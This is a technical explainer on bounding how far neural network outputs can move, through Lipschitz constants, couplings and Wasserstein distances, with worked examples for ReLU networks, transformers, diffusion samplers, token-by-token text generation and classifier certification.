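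This example also shows that the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, with the activations left out, isn't always a lower bound on the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues assumed it was, and concluded that their results were nearly exact because they came close to it. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the norm is 2, but the true constant is 1. For ReLU networks, LipSDP's answer can't fall below this norm, so being close to it doesn't show that the answer is close to the true constant.

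The most accurate of the three published variants added constraints that coupled pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) proved it unsound in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their counterexample is a network that outputs the difference between two tanh neurons. This output closely follows a cosine, so its slope reaches about 1, yet the method certifies an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant. The error arises because any change in the input shifts both neurons' inputs by the same amount, and the coupling constraint then implies that their outputs also shift equally, leaving the difference unchanged. The two neurons actually respond differently because they sit at different points on the tanh curve. The variants without coupling remain valid for activations whose slope is never negative. These include ReLU and tanh but not GELU, which is common in transformers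 and has a slope that dips to about −0.13.

Computation time limits the method most. Using one multiplier per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for a layer of 3,000. They also handled 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by splitting a 500-layer network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' constants, which brings back the looseness of the norm product at the 99 junctions between pieces.

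Later methods reduce the computation. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) exploits the many zeros in the matrix and gets exactly LipSDP's answer. *ECLipsE* (2024) solves one small program per layer, and its fast version replaces each program with a formula. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the full version is nearly as tight as LipSDP and its memory use doesn't grow with depth, while the fast version is usually looser. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-family methods as much less scalable than the norm product.

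An improvement that takes less computation uses the identity relu(x) = (x + |x|)/2 to split a two-layer network into the average of a linear part, with norm ‖W₁W₀‖, and a part whose Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W₁‖‖W₀‖. For the absolute value, this gives a bound of (0 + 2)/2 = 1 without any optimisation. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with norms that weight the neurons differently, and gets much tighter global constants for control networks without slowing the verifier.

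### Bounds near one input

A local certificate needs L only on a small ball around x, where many neurons can't switch on or off. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, a method by Weng and colleagues that first computes a range for every neuron's input over the ball. A neuron acts as the identity if its range is entirely positive and outputs zero if its range is entirely negative, so only the rest are uncertain. If x lies between 1 and 3, relu(x) is on and relu(−x) is off, so the computed local constant of relu(x) − relu(−x) is exactly 1, whereas LipSDP gives 2. If x lies between −1 and 1, both neurons are uncertain and the bound is 2 again.

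Ranges can also bound the output directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Interval propagation passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. For |x| with x between −1 and 1, this method puts each of the two neurons between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. Ten blocks in a row still give 0 to 2, because the input to every block after the first is never negative. The norm product would allow the output to move by 1,024.

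Linear propagation keeps the dependence on x by bounding each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between straight lines. For x in [−1, 1], relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels the x terms and gives |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum.

Badings and colleagues find that interval propagation generally gives tighter bounds than Lipschitz constants for control networks whose input space is split into small cells. On larger regions, more neurons become uncertain and the advantage shrinks. For a stochastic model, the bound must also hold for the noise, so the range calculation must treat z as a second input with its own limits. Gaussian noise has no limits, so the truncation or averaging from the previous section is needed here too.

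### Why sampled gradients certify nothing

A certificate needs an upper bound on L. The easiest way to estimate L is to compute the gradient at many inputs and keep the largest norm, but this gives only a lower bound, because the true constant is at least as large as the gradient norm at any input.

An estimate from random samples can fall far below the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat up to 0.9995 and then rises with slope 1,000. A thousand random samples all miss the steep part 61% of the time, and the estimate is then zero instead of 1,000. The problem is worse in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a steep region half as wide as the domain in every coordinate fills only about 10^−30 of the domain's volume.

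CLEVER, also by Weng and colleagues, fits a statistical distribution to the largest sampled norms and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as its estimate. This estimate may exceed every sample, but it isn't guaranteed to exceed the true constant, and Luo and colleagues list CLEVER among the methods without formal certificates. Chu (2026) raises a related objection in *Concave Certificates*, that robustness estimates based on gradients at the data points hold only as the perturbation shrinks to zero. Sampling is still useful alongside a certified upper bound, because the true constant must lie between the largest sampled norm and that bound.

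The table applies four methods to the small examples. For the ten blocks, the LipSDP entry multiplies the constants of the separate blocks.

| Method | Absolute value | Identity from two ReLUs | Ten absolute-value blocks | Valid upper bound? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 2 | 2 | 1,024 | Yes, if no norm is too small | One norm per layer |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | A semidefinite program |
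| Local bound for x from 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Only in that range | Ranges for every neuron |
| Largest sampled gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | One gradient per sample |
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Designers can also fix the constant before training. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that the norm product is 1. In the absolute-value network, this divides both layers by √2, so one block outputs |x|/2 and ten blocks output |x|/1,024. The bound is now 1 and the true constant is 1/1,024, so the slack is as large as before, and the network is now almost flat. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is a general problem, because a layer with a bound of 1 can shrink the gradient but never enlarge it, so the shrinkage accumulates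 with depth.

The remedy is to use layers that preserve the gradient's length. The linear layers use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1, and ReLU is replaced with an activation such as GroupSort, which sorts small groups of neurons by value. For example, a network can compute |x| by mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting the pair to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and applying a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2. Every layer has norm 1, so the bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|.

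A suitable skip connection also works. The layer x + 2relu(−x) equals |x|, and it belongs to a family whose Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the weights, as Brau and colleagues explain. The general rule for skip connections would give a bound of 3 for this layer.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. The first is a penalty during training, which pulls them towards orthogonality but usually leaves them slightly off, so the final norms still need to be bounded. The second is a formula that converts free parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square θ. The third is an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step.

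Convolutions, the standard layers for images, are harder. Li and colleagues show that orthogonal convolutions form many disconnected pieces, so gradient descent can't move between them. Doubling the number of channels lets a single piece represent every convolution in their construction. *LipNeXt* (2026) drops convolutions and scales 1-Lipschitz image classifiers to billions of parameters, whereas earlier designs had stopped improving at much smaller sizes.

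### Attention has no global constant

In attention, the core of a transformer, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

An example with two tokens shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, all the weight matrices equal 1, the first token is 0, and the second is a. The first token's dot products are both zero, so the softmax gives each token a weight of ½ and the first token's output is a/2. If the first token moves to a small number t, the dot products become t² and ta, and the softmax shifts weight between two values that are far apart when a is large. The output's slope at t = 0 is ½ + a²/4, which is 25.5 for a = 10, about 2,500 for a = 100, and grows without limit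 as a increases.

On bounded inputs a constant exists. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin, Ablin and Peyré for n tokens whose vectors have length at most R:

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here W_V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging, and A combines the two matrices used in the dot products. With both norms equal to 1 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 120 for R = 1 and about 11,000 for R = 10. Multiplying the bounds for twelve layers at R = 10 gives more than 10^48. A later bound by Yudin and colleagues includes the derivative of the softmax, so it shrinks when each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Because that derivative depends on the input, a certificate has to use its largest value over the whole allowed region.

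Most transformers apply layer normalisation before attention, which rescales every token to a standard length and so bounds R. But Brau and colleagues point out that the gain of layer normalisation grows without limit as the entries of a token's vector approach one another, unless the implementation adds a small constant to the denominator. The Lipschitz constant then has to cover the case where the entries are nearly equal.

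### Transformers trained under a bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture so that a finite bound exists, and limits the weights throughout training. It removes layer normalisation, scales the dot products down further, and replaces each skip connection with a weighted average of the block's input and output. The calculation first bounds the size of the activations at each layer, then uses those limits to bound each block's constant.

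A small model of 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a Lipschitz constant below 2. At 145 million parameters, on internet text, the unconstrained baseline reached 39.4%, while a model with a constant of 10 reached 21.2%. Accuracy was 36.5% with a bound of 10^110, and matching the baseline took a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training data.

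A bound of 10^264 guarantees nothing in practice, and it is probably far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This is evidence that the bound is loose, but like a sampled gradient, it can't replace the bound.

Even the constant of 10 gives only a weak guarantee on the model's next-token probabilities, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square. One of the roughly 50,000 logits can change a lot while the root mean square stays small. With the softmax bound from the previous section, the guarantee is non-vacuous only when the token embeddings, which have a root mean square of at most 1, move by less than about 0.001.

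Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified for perturbations as large as those certified for convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz transformers are currently of use for stabilising training rather than for certification.

### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

A small constant rules out some functions. Suppose two inputs at distance 1 have different labels, and the classifier's vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 from one input to the other, so the correct class can't lead by more than 0.71 at both. A softmax turns a lead of 0.71 into a probability of 67%. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is therefore at least 0.40 on at least one of the inputs, however long training continues.

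The classifier can still get both labels right. Béthune and colleagues, whom Newhouse and colleagues cite, observe that dividing the logits by L makes any L-Lipschitz classifier 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. The constant therefore means little without the margin, the gap between the top two scores. In the example, a temperature of 0.1 in the training loss raises the predicted probability from 67% to 99.9% for the same scores. Brau and colleagues report that the temperature and a margin built into the loss control the balance between accuracy and the size of the perturbations a network can withstand.

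Experiments support this for small classifiers. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. Brau and colleagues also cite a theorem by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The case of several outputs remains open.

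The Lipschitz constant also doesn't measure how far a steep stretch extends. Chu notes that ReLU, tanh and a sigmoid multiplied by 4 all have constant 1 but needn't be equally robust. If the input to tanh changes by 10, the output changes by less than 2, but the Lipschitz bound allows a change of up to 10.

Rescaling the logits leaves the result unchanged only when the top label is all that matters. Dividing a language model's logits by L flattens the probabilities it samples from, which changes the text it produces. Rescaling also can't restore the accuracy that the 145-million-parameter model lost, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that adjusting the temperature during training might help, but they didn't test it.

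## Carrying the bound through loops, pipelines and generated sequences

A Lipschitz constant for one model call isn't enough when a system calls the model repeatedly and feeds each output back in. A planner may simulate a robot's next 200 states, an image generator refines noise over dozens of steps, and a language model generates each word using its own earlier text as input. A small shift in the first input can grow or shrink at every call.

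### Constants multiply

Suppose the first step of a pipeline has W1 constant L₁ and the second has W1 constant L₂. When the pipeline runs on inputs x and x′, we can couple the first step's outputs so that their expected distance is at most L₁ · d(x, x′). For each resulting pair (y, y′), we can couple the second step's outputs so that their expected distance is at most L₂ · d(y, y′). Averaging over the pairs gives at most L₂L₁ · d(x, x′), so the constants multiply. L₂ must hold for every pair the first coupling can produce, so a local certificate for the second step may not be enough.

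A per-step constant of 1.05 multiplies the initial shift by about 17,000 over 200 steps, while 0.95 shrinks it to 0.000035 of its original size. Small errors in the constant also compound. Using 1.04 when the true value is 1.05 gives a factor of 2,550, which is nearly seven times too small.

From the second step on, the input is random. A global constant K still applies, as it does for a shifted data population, so input distributions at W1 distance w lead to output distributions at most Kw apart. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* for a simulator that applies a randomly chosen deterministic function to each state to get the next. The choice doesn't depend on the state, and every function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. Their proof uses the shared-noise coupling, with the chosen function as z.

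Taking the worst function can make the bound very loose. In Asadi and colleagues' grid example, a robot that tries to move up does so with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. If a wall blocks one of two neighbouring robots and the other moves, the distance between them grows from 1 to 2, so K = 2. On a grid of four squares by three, no two squares are more than 5 steps apart, so the bound is vacuous after three moves.

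As with a single call, averaging over the random choice is valid for W1 and can give a much tighter bound. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. Using the larger factor at every step gives a bound of 1.5²⁰, about 3,300, after 20 steps. The average factor is 1 per step, so the averaged bound stays at 1 for a chain of any length. For positive starting values this bound is exact, because the two means stay the same distance apart. The median gap after 20 steps is only 0.06 of the original, but a few runs with many factors of 1.5 keep the average at 1.

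### Errors that enter at every step

A simulator also makes a fresh error at each step. Asadi and colleagues assume that, from any state, its next-state distribution is within W1 distance Δ of the real one. The error after n steps is then at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)),

because an error made at one step passes through all the later ones. The table gives both kinds of growth over 200 steps.

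| Constant per step | Factor on a shift at the start | Total from an error Δ at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.000035 | 20Δ |
| 1 | 1 | 200Δ |
| 1.05 | 17,000 | 346,000Δ |

K can be the constant of the simulator or of the real environment, whichever is smaller. This helps because an engineer can build a simulator network with a known constant but can't do the same for the real environment. The bound is the best possible without further assumptions. If the real step multiplies the state by K and the simulator multiplies it by K and adds Δ, the error equals the sum exactly.

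The theorem applies to a sequence of actions fixed in advance. When a policy chooses actions from the state, K also depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant, and disturbances to the policy's input at each control step add up in the same way.

A small K doesn't guarantee a good simulator. Asadi and colleagues trained policies inside learned simulators whose weights they had limited, using two standard control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum). The policies did best at an intermediate limit. A likely reason is that a network with a very small K can't reproduce the real dynamics, so Δ rises as K falls.

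### Proof rules for programs

Real systems mix random draws with ordinary code, and a proof about one has to follow that code. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) introduced a logic for this called EpRHL. Each statement in it means that if two runs start at distance z, some coupling of their outputs has an expected distance of at most αz + β. Chaining two statements composes their formulas. Repeating one step n times gives αⁿz + β(1 + α + … + α^(n−1)), which combines the two columns of the table above.

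Restricting the formulas to the form αz + β means the average of z is enough to calculate the average of the result. It wouldn't be enough if the second step turned a distance of z into z². If the distance has a 1% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0, its average is 1, but the average of its square is 100.

Aguirre and colleagues recast the method as a calculus that works backwards through a program. It starts with a distance D between the final states and computes a bound on the expected value of D as a function of the two starting states. B(c, D) denotes the bound that a command c produces from D.

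| Command | Bound before the command |
|---|---|
| Set x to e | D, with each run's value of e in place of its x |
| Draw x at random | The average of D under any coupling of the two draws |
| c, then c′ | B(c, B(c′, D)) |
| If e, do c; otherwise c′ | The bound for the shared branch, or infinity if the runs take different branches |
| While e, do c | Any I that passes the test below |

The function I is an *invariant*, a guess at a bound that holds on each iteration of the loop. It must be at least B(c, I) when both runs continue, at least D when both stop, and infinite when only one stops. Finding such an I avoids having to work out the loop step by step.

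For example, suppose a loop runs N times, each time drawing z as −1 or 1 and setting x to 0.95x + z. The final distance between two runs is |x₁ − x₂|. If both runs use the same z, each pass multiplies this distance by 0.95. After n passes, a candidate invariant is I = 0.95^(N−n)|x₁ − x₂|, or infinity if the two loop counters differ. Each pass also lowers the exponent by one, so I stays constant. At n = N, I equals the final distance. The bound for the whole loop is therefore I at n = 0, which is 0.95^N times the initial distance.

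Aguirre and colleagues prove that the calculus is sound, meaning its result never falls below the true Wasserstein distance between the outputs. Their proof covers random draws from discrete distributions, so it must be extended to cover Gaussian noise on the real line. Barthe and colleagues implemented EpRHL in the proof assistant EasyCrypt and checked their main examples by machine.

Both groups apply their rules to stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on one randomly chosen example at a time. The perturbation here replaces one of n training examples. The coupling makes both runs pick the same position in the training set at each step, so they see different examples with probability 1/n. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough, an update on a shared example never widens the gap between the two runs' parameters. An update on the replaced example widens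 it by at most 2αℓ, where α is the step size and ℓ bounds the slope of the loss. The expected gap therefore grows by at most 2αℓ/n per step. With 50,000 examples, α = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, it is at most 0.04 after 10,000 steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so an update on a shared example can widen the gap and the per-step constant can exceed 1.

A second example from Aguirre and colleagues is TD(0), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that starts from an arbitrary table of guesses and estimates how much reward will follow each state. TD(0) contracts, because each sweep through the states multiplies the largest difference between two tables by at most 1 − α + αγ on average, where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future reward. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the factor is 0.99, so after 500 sweeps less than 1% of the initial difference remains on average.

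### Better couplings than identical draws

Giving both runs the same random draws at a step isn't always the best choice. Aguirre and colleagues analyse a random walk on strings of N bits. Each step draws a number from 0 to N and flips the bit with that number, or no bit if the number is 0. If two runs always flip the same bit, the number of bits on which they differ never changes, so the per-step constant is 1.

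A different coupling brings the runs together. It lists the positions where the strings differ. When the first run flips one of them, the second run flips the next on the list, returning to the start after the last. Together, the two flips remove two differences. When only one difference remains, one run flips it while the other draws 0. On all other draws, the runs do the same thing. The constant becomes (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is about 0.98 for N = 100.

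When two runs start from 100-bit strings that differ in every bit, the expected fraction of differing bits after 500 steps is at most 0.000045. Distinct strings differ in at least 1% of their bits, so the total variation distance between the two runs' distributions is at most 0.0045. If both runs had used identical random draws, the bound would have stayed at its starting value.

### Where coupling one step at a time loses

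Choosing the best coupling at each step may not produce the best coupling of the whole program. Aguirre and colleagues show this with two fair coin tosses. The first run tosses to set x and then y, while the second sets y and then x. Both runs end with two independent fair bits, so the distance between their final distributions of (x, y) is 0.

Suppose we try to make the outcomes agree one toss at a time. After the first toss, the first run has fixed its x and the second run has fixed its y. The final pairs match only if the first run's second toss equals the second run's y and the second run's second toss equals the first run's x. Each of these events has probability ½, so no coupling of the second tosses makes the pairs agree more than half of the time. Step-by-step coupling therefore gives a bound of ½, however the first tosses are coupled.

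The coupling that achieves 0 sets the first run's first coin equal to the second run's second coin, and the first run's second coin equal to the second run's first. The first run's x then determines what the second run will toss next. The sequence rule doesn't permit this, because it requires the second step to have its usual distribution from every pair of intermediate states.

### When the runs take different branches

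In the coin example, the program tests a bit b to decide which variable to set, and b differs between the two runs. The branch rule therefore gives a bound of infinity, which is even worse than ½. It does this because one branch might run forever with some probability. That branch's output distribution would then have total mass below 1, and no coupling exists between distributions of unequal mass.

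If every branch terminates with probability 1, finite bounds are available. Aguirre and colleagues add rules that advance one run while the other stays fixed, and apply them to a program that tosses a biased coin a given number of times and counts the heads. In one example, heads has probability 0.3 and the two runs make 100 and 105 tosses. The base rules give an infinite bound because one loop stops first. The added rules give 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is exact because the average counts differ by 1.5.

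A cruder fix works whenever the outputs have a finite diameter. If both runs terminate, and they take different branches with probability q under the coupling, the mismatches add at most q times the diameter to the bound. For a branch that tests whether a sensor reading is above a limit, q is the chance that the two readings fall on opposite sides of the limit.

*Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (2025) shows that a later logic, eRHL, can prove every true bound for programs that terminate with probability 1, provided the output distance is bounded. The coin example meets both conditions, so eRHL can prove that the distance is 0, using a rule that admits any theorem about couplings. Someone still has to find the coupling that crosses time steps, and for a large program that may be all of the difficulty.

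### Flow and diffusion samplers

A flow generator moves a sample along a velocity field v from time 0 to time T. On a computer it takes N steps of length h = T/N, each of which replaces the state u with u + h·v(u). If the velocity changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, one step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + hL. Over all N steps the constants multiply to

(1 + LT/N)^N ≤ e^(LT).

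For L = 5 and T = 1, fifty steps give a factor of 117, which approaches e^5 ≈ 148 as the steps get shorter. The exponential is called the *Grönwall factor*. By Grönwall's inequality, a gap that grows at a rate of at most L times its own size can grow by a factor of at most e^(Lt) in time t.

*MintFlow* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to changes made partway through generation. It nudges a half-finished sample at time s so that the finished one meets a constraint, such as matching the known pixels of a damaged photograph. Measured in W2, the nudges shift the final distribution by at most e^(L(T−s)) times their root-mean-square size. With L = 5 and T = 1, the factor is 148 for a nudge at the start but only 1.65 at s = 0.9. The theorem guides the design, but L is usually unknown, and without it the theorem gives no numerical bound. *MintFlow* therefore chooses s with a simpler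 rule that penalises large nudges and long remaining times.

The earlier bound for a flow generator with a perturbed conditioning input also follows from composition. If the velocity changes by at most L_c per unit change in the conditioning input, the gap is at most the sum from the simulator theorem with Δ = hL_c‖c − c′‖ and K = 1 + hL. As the steps get shorter, this sum tends to the earlier bound.

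Diffusion samplers also add fresh Gaussian noise at each step. If both runs use the same noise, and its scale depends on time but not on the state, the noise cancels in the difference between the runs. The gap then obeys the same inequality as for a flow.

The Grönwall factor can be far too large because L ignores direction. If the velocity is −5u, every run heads towards zero and the gap shrinks by e⁻⁵, about 0.007, in one unit of time. The Lipschitz constant is still 5, so the bound is 148. A *one-sided* constant λ takes direction into account. It is the smallest number for which

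(u − u′)·(v(u) − v(u′)) ≤ λ‖u − u′‖²

for all pairs of states. It never exceeds L and can be negative. For a sampler with steps of length h, expanding the squared gap gives a per-step constant of √(1 + 2hλ + h²L²). In the example λ = −5, so with fifty steps the constant is 0.9 and the total is 0.005, which is exact. For a learned image generator, someone still has to prove a useful value of λ or L for the network.

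### Text, one token at a time

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a perturbed prompt changes the distribution of the next token by at most 0.01 in TV, given any preceding text that is the same in both runs. Under the maximal coupling, the next tokens then agree with probability at least 0.99, and the first n tokens all agree with probability at least 0.99ⁿ. For 500 tokens this is 0.66%, so the certified bound on the TV between the two distributions over texts is 0.993. To guarantee a 90% chance that the 500-token texts are identical, the per-token TV would have to be at most 0.0002.

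Once the texts differ, the assumption no longer applies, and everything after that point may differ too. If the output metric counts the positions where two texts differ, the certified bound on the expected count is 402 out of 500. A metric that assigns a small distance to two wordings of the same answer might give a smaller bound, but proving it would require bounding how the model behaves after the texts diverge.

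The bound of 0.993 can't be improved given only the per-token TV. Suppose the original model never writes a certain token and the perturbed one writes it with probability 1% at each position. The token then appears in a 500-token text with probability 0.993, which is exactly the TV between the texts. Now suppose the model chooses each time between two tokens, and the perturbation moves the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.51. The per-token TV is still 0.01, but the TV between 500-token texts is only about 0.18. As with the coin tosses, the best coupling of whole texts makes them differ less often than the best coupling at each step does.

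A bound on the logits rules out the first case, because giving a token positive probability where it had none would take an infinite change in its logit. It also leads to a better bound for long texts. Let R be the largest logit change minus the smallest, for any text so far. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions is then at most R²/8, by Hoeffding's lemma. Divergences add along a sequence, so for n tokens the total is at most nR²/8. Pinsker's inequality, which says that TV is at most the square root of half the divergence, gives

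TV ≤ R√n/4.

For one token, this bound is the softmax bound of R/4. For longer texts it grows with √n, while the step-by-step bound at first grows in proportion to n. The table uses R = 0.04, which gives a per-token TV of at most 0.01.

| Tokens | TV bound from coupling each token | TV bound from adding divergences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.45 |

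At 500 tokens, the second method guarantees that some coupling makes the texts identical at least 77% of the time. The method fails for samplers that discard unlikely tokens before drawing, because a discarded token has probability zero and the divergence can then be infinite.

### Sampling text with shared noise

The maximal coupling needs both next-token distributions at once, which works in a proof but is awkward in a running system. The *Gumbel-max* method avoids this. It adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two runs that use the same random numbers are coupled, even if neither uses the other's probabilities.

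Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use this method to compare different models on the same prompt. They note that the default sampler in the machine-learning library PyTorch already works this way, so giving the models the same random seed is enough. Sharing a seed doesn't change any model's output distribution. When two models tend to be right or wrong together under the same noise, the difference between their scores varies less from run to run. In tests on multiple-choice, mathematics and coding questions, the method cut the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%.

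A certificate compares one model on two prompts, but the same coupling applies. Its cost relative to the maximal coupling is easy to bound. For next-token distributions p and q, both runs pick token v with probability

1 / Σ_u max(p(u)/p(v), q(u)/q(v)).

With shared Gumbel noise, both runs pick token v with probability at least min(p(v), q(v))/(1 + TV). Summing over tokens, the runs disagree with probability at most 2TV/(1 + TV), which is less than twice the rate under the maximal coupling. In the earlier example of ten equally likely items, the runs disagree 1.8% of the time with shared Gumbel noise, 9% with a shared uniform number, and 1% with the maximal coupling.

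Over 500 tokens with a per-token TV of 0.01, even a factor of two lowers the guaranteed chance of identical texts from 0.66% to 0.005%. Shared Gumbel noise is therefore more useful for running paired tests than for proving bounds on long texts.

### Pipelines with discrete decisions

Many deployed systems surround a language model with software that retrieves documents, checks claims and approves actions. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes certificates for these steps, which are deterministic, but not for the language model itself.

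Each layer i has a *gain* gᵢ and a *margin* mᵢ. If its input moves by less than mᵢ, its output moves by at most gᵢ times as much and any decision it makes stays the same. The final decision is then safe for every initial perturbation smaller than

B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁g₂ ⋯ gᵢ₋₁).

For instance, suppose three layers have gains 2, 3 and 1 and margins 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Dividing each margin by the product of the earlier layers' gains gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15, and B is the smallest of these, 0.15. The third layer sets the limit even though it has the largest margin, because the perturbation can grow sixfold before reaching it.

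A layer that makes a discrete decision has gain 0. While its input stays within the margin, its output doesn't change, so the perturbation goes no further. Koomullil's example has seven layers, with gains 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and margins 0.12, 50, 3, 0.08, 0.77, 1, 1. The budget B is 0.12, the margin of the first layer. The fourth layer's margin of 0.08 is smaller but doesn't affect B, because the second layer has already stopped the perturbation. Koomullil's description of the budget of such a pipeline as its tightest single-layer margin therefore doesn't fit this example, since it would give 0.08.

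The first layer turns a text query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and 0.12 is a distance between embeddings. Koomullil measures how far the embedding moves over a finite list of rewordings. Extending the guarantee to other rewordings requires a Lipschitz bound on the encoder that computes the embedding, which the framework leaves as a separate hypothesis. The framework also relies on a person or another model to judge which rewordings keep the meaning.

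The margin of the embedding layer is the largest movement found over that list. An encoder whose embeddings move more when someone rewords a query therefore gets a larger margin, and possibly a larger budget. The margin measures how much embedding movement the certificate covers, not how close the query is to a different answer.

Koomullil also tested whether edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve it. They did in 98–100% of long paragraphs but in only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. For most of those short queries, no threshold on embedding distance could accept every harmless rewording and reject every edit that changes the meaning.

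Koomullil states the composition theorem for any number of layers and gives a proof by induction, but hasn't yet formalised the general proof. Lean, a proof checker, has verified only the two-layer case.

A stochastic model in the middle of the pipeline needs a different argument, because no margin can make two random outputs identical. Suppose its output shifts by at most w in W1 and then enters a discrete decision that stays the same under any change smaller than m. By Markov's inequality, the coupled outputs differ by m or more with probability at most w/m, so the distribution of the decision changes by at most w/m in TV. For a shift of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 0.1. The bound requires a margin of m at every output the unperturbed model can produce. If some outputs are closer than that to the decision boundary, the bound must also include their probability.

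## Certifying a classifier's decision

A classifier usually returns the label with the highest score or probability. Even a tiny shift in the output can change that label, so certifying it requires checking that its lead over the other labels is large enough to withstand the shift.

### The margin test

Suppose a deterministic network turns each input into a vector of scores f(x), one per class, and has Lipschitz constant L for Euclidean distances. Let A be the top class and B any other class. A's lead over B is f_A(x) − f_B(x), which is the dot product of f(x) with a vector that has 1 in position A, −1 in position B and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if the input moves by at most ε, the lead changes by at most

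√2 · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ε.

A therefore keeps the top score if it leads the runner-up, B, by more than √2 · L · ε. The worst case is a perturbation that lowers A's score and raises B's by the same amount. The certified radius is the margin between the two scores divided by √2 · L, so a margin of 0.5 with L = 1 gives a radius of about 0.35. Li and colleagues use this test for their 1-Lipschitz networks.

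*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version of the test with a separate Lipschitz constant for A's lead over each other class. This can help a lot when two classes use similar features. Suppose the last layer takes two features from a 1-Lipschitz network and computes A's score with weights (1, 0) and B's with weights (0.8, 0.6). The layer's spectral norm is 1.34, so the general test requires a lead of 1.90ε. But A's lead over B depends only on the difference between their weights, (0.2, −0.6), which has length 0.63. Using this length as the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius three times as large.

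### When the output is a distribution over labels

Labels have no natural distance beyond "same or different", so for a classifier that returns a distribution over labels, the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) equals the total variation distance (TV). If a certificate bounds the TV by τ, the top label's probability falls by at most τ and any other label's rises by at most τ. The top label therefore stays the most probable if it leads by more than 2τ. This threshold can't be lowered, because moving probability τ from the top label to the runner-up cuts the lead by exactly 2τ. The guarantee covers the most probable label but not a label sampled from the distribution.

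For a softmax classifier, comparing logits works better than comparing probabilities. With two classes and a logit lead of 6, for example, the softmax probabilities are 99.75% and 0.25%. If R is the largest logit change minus the smallest, the logit lead falls by at most R, so the label is safe for any R below 6. The softmax bound from earlier gives a TV of at most R/4, and the probability lead is 0.995, so the TV test certifies only R below 1.99. However confident the network is, the TV test never certifies an R of 2 or more, because the probability lead can't exceed 1.

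### Smoothing as a coupling of noisy inputs

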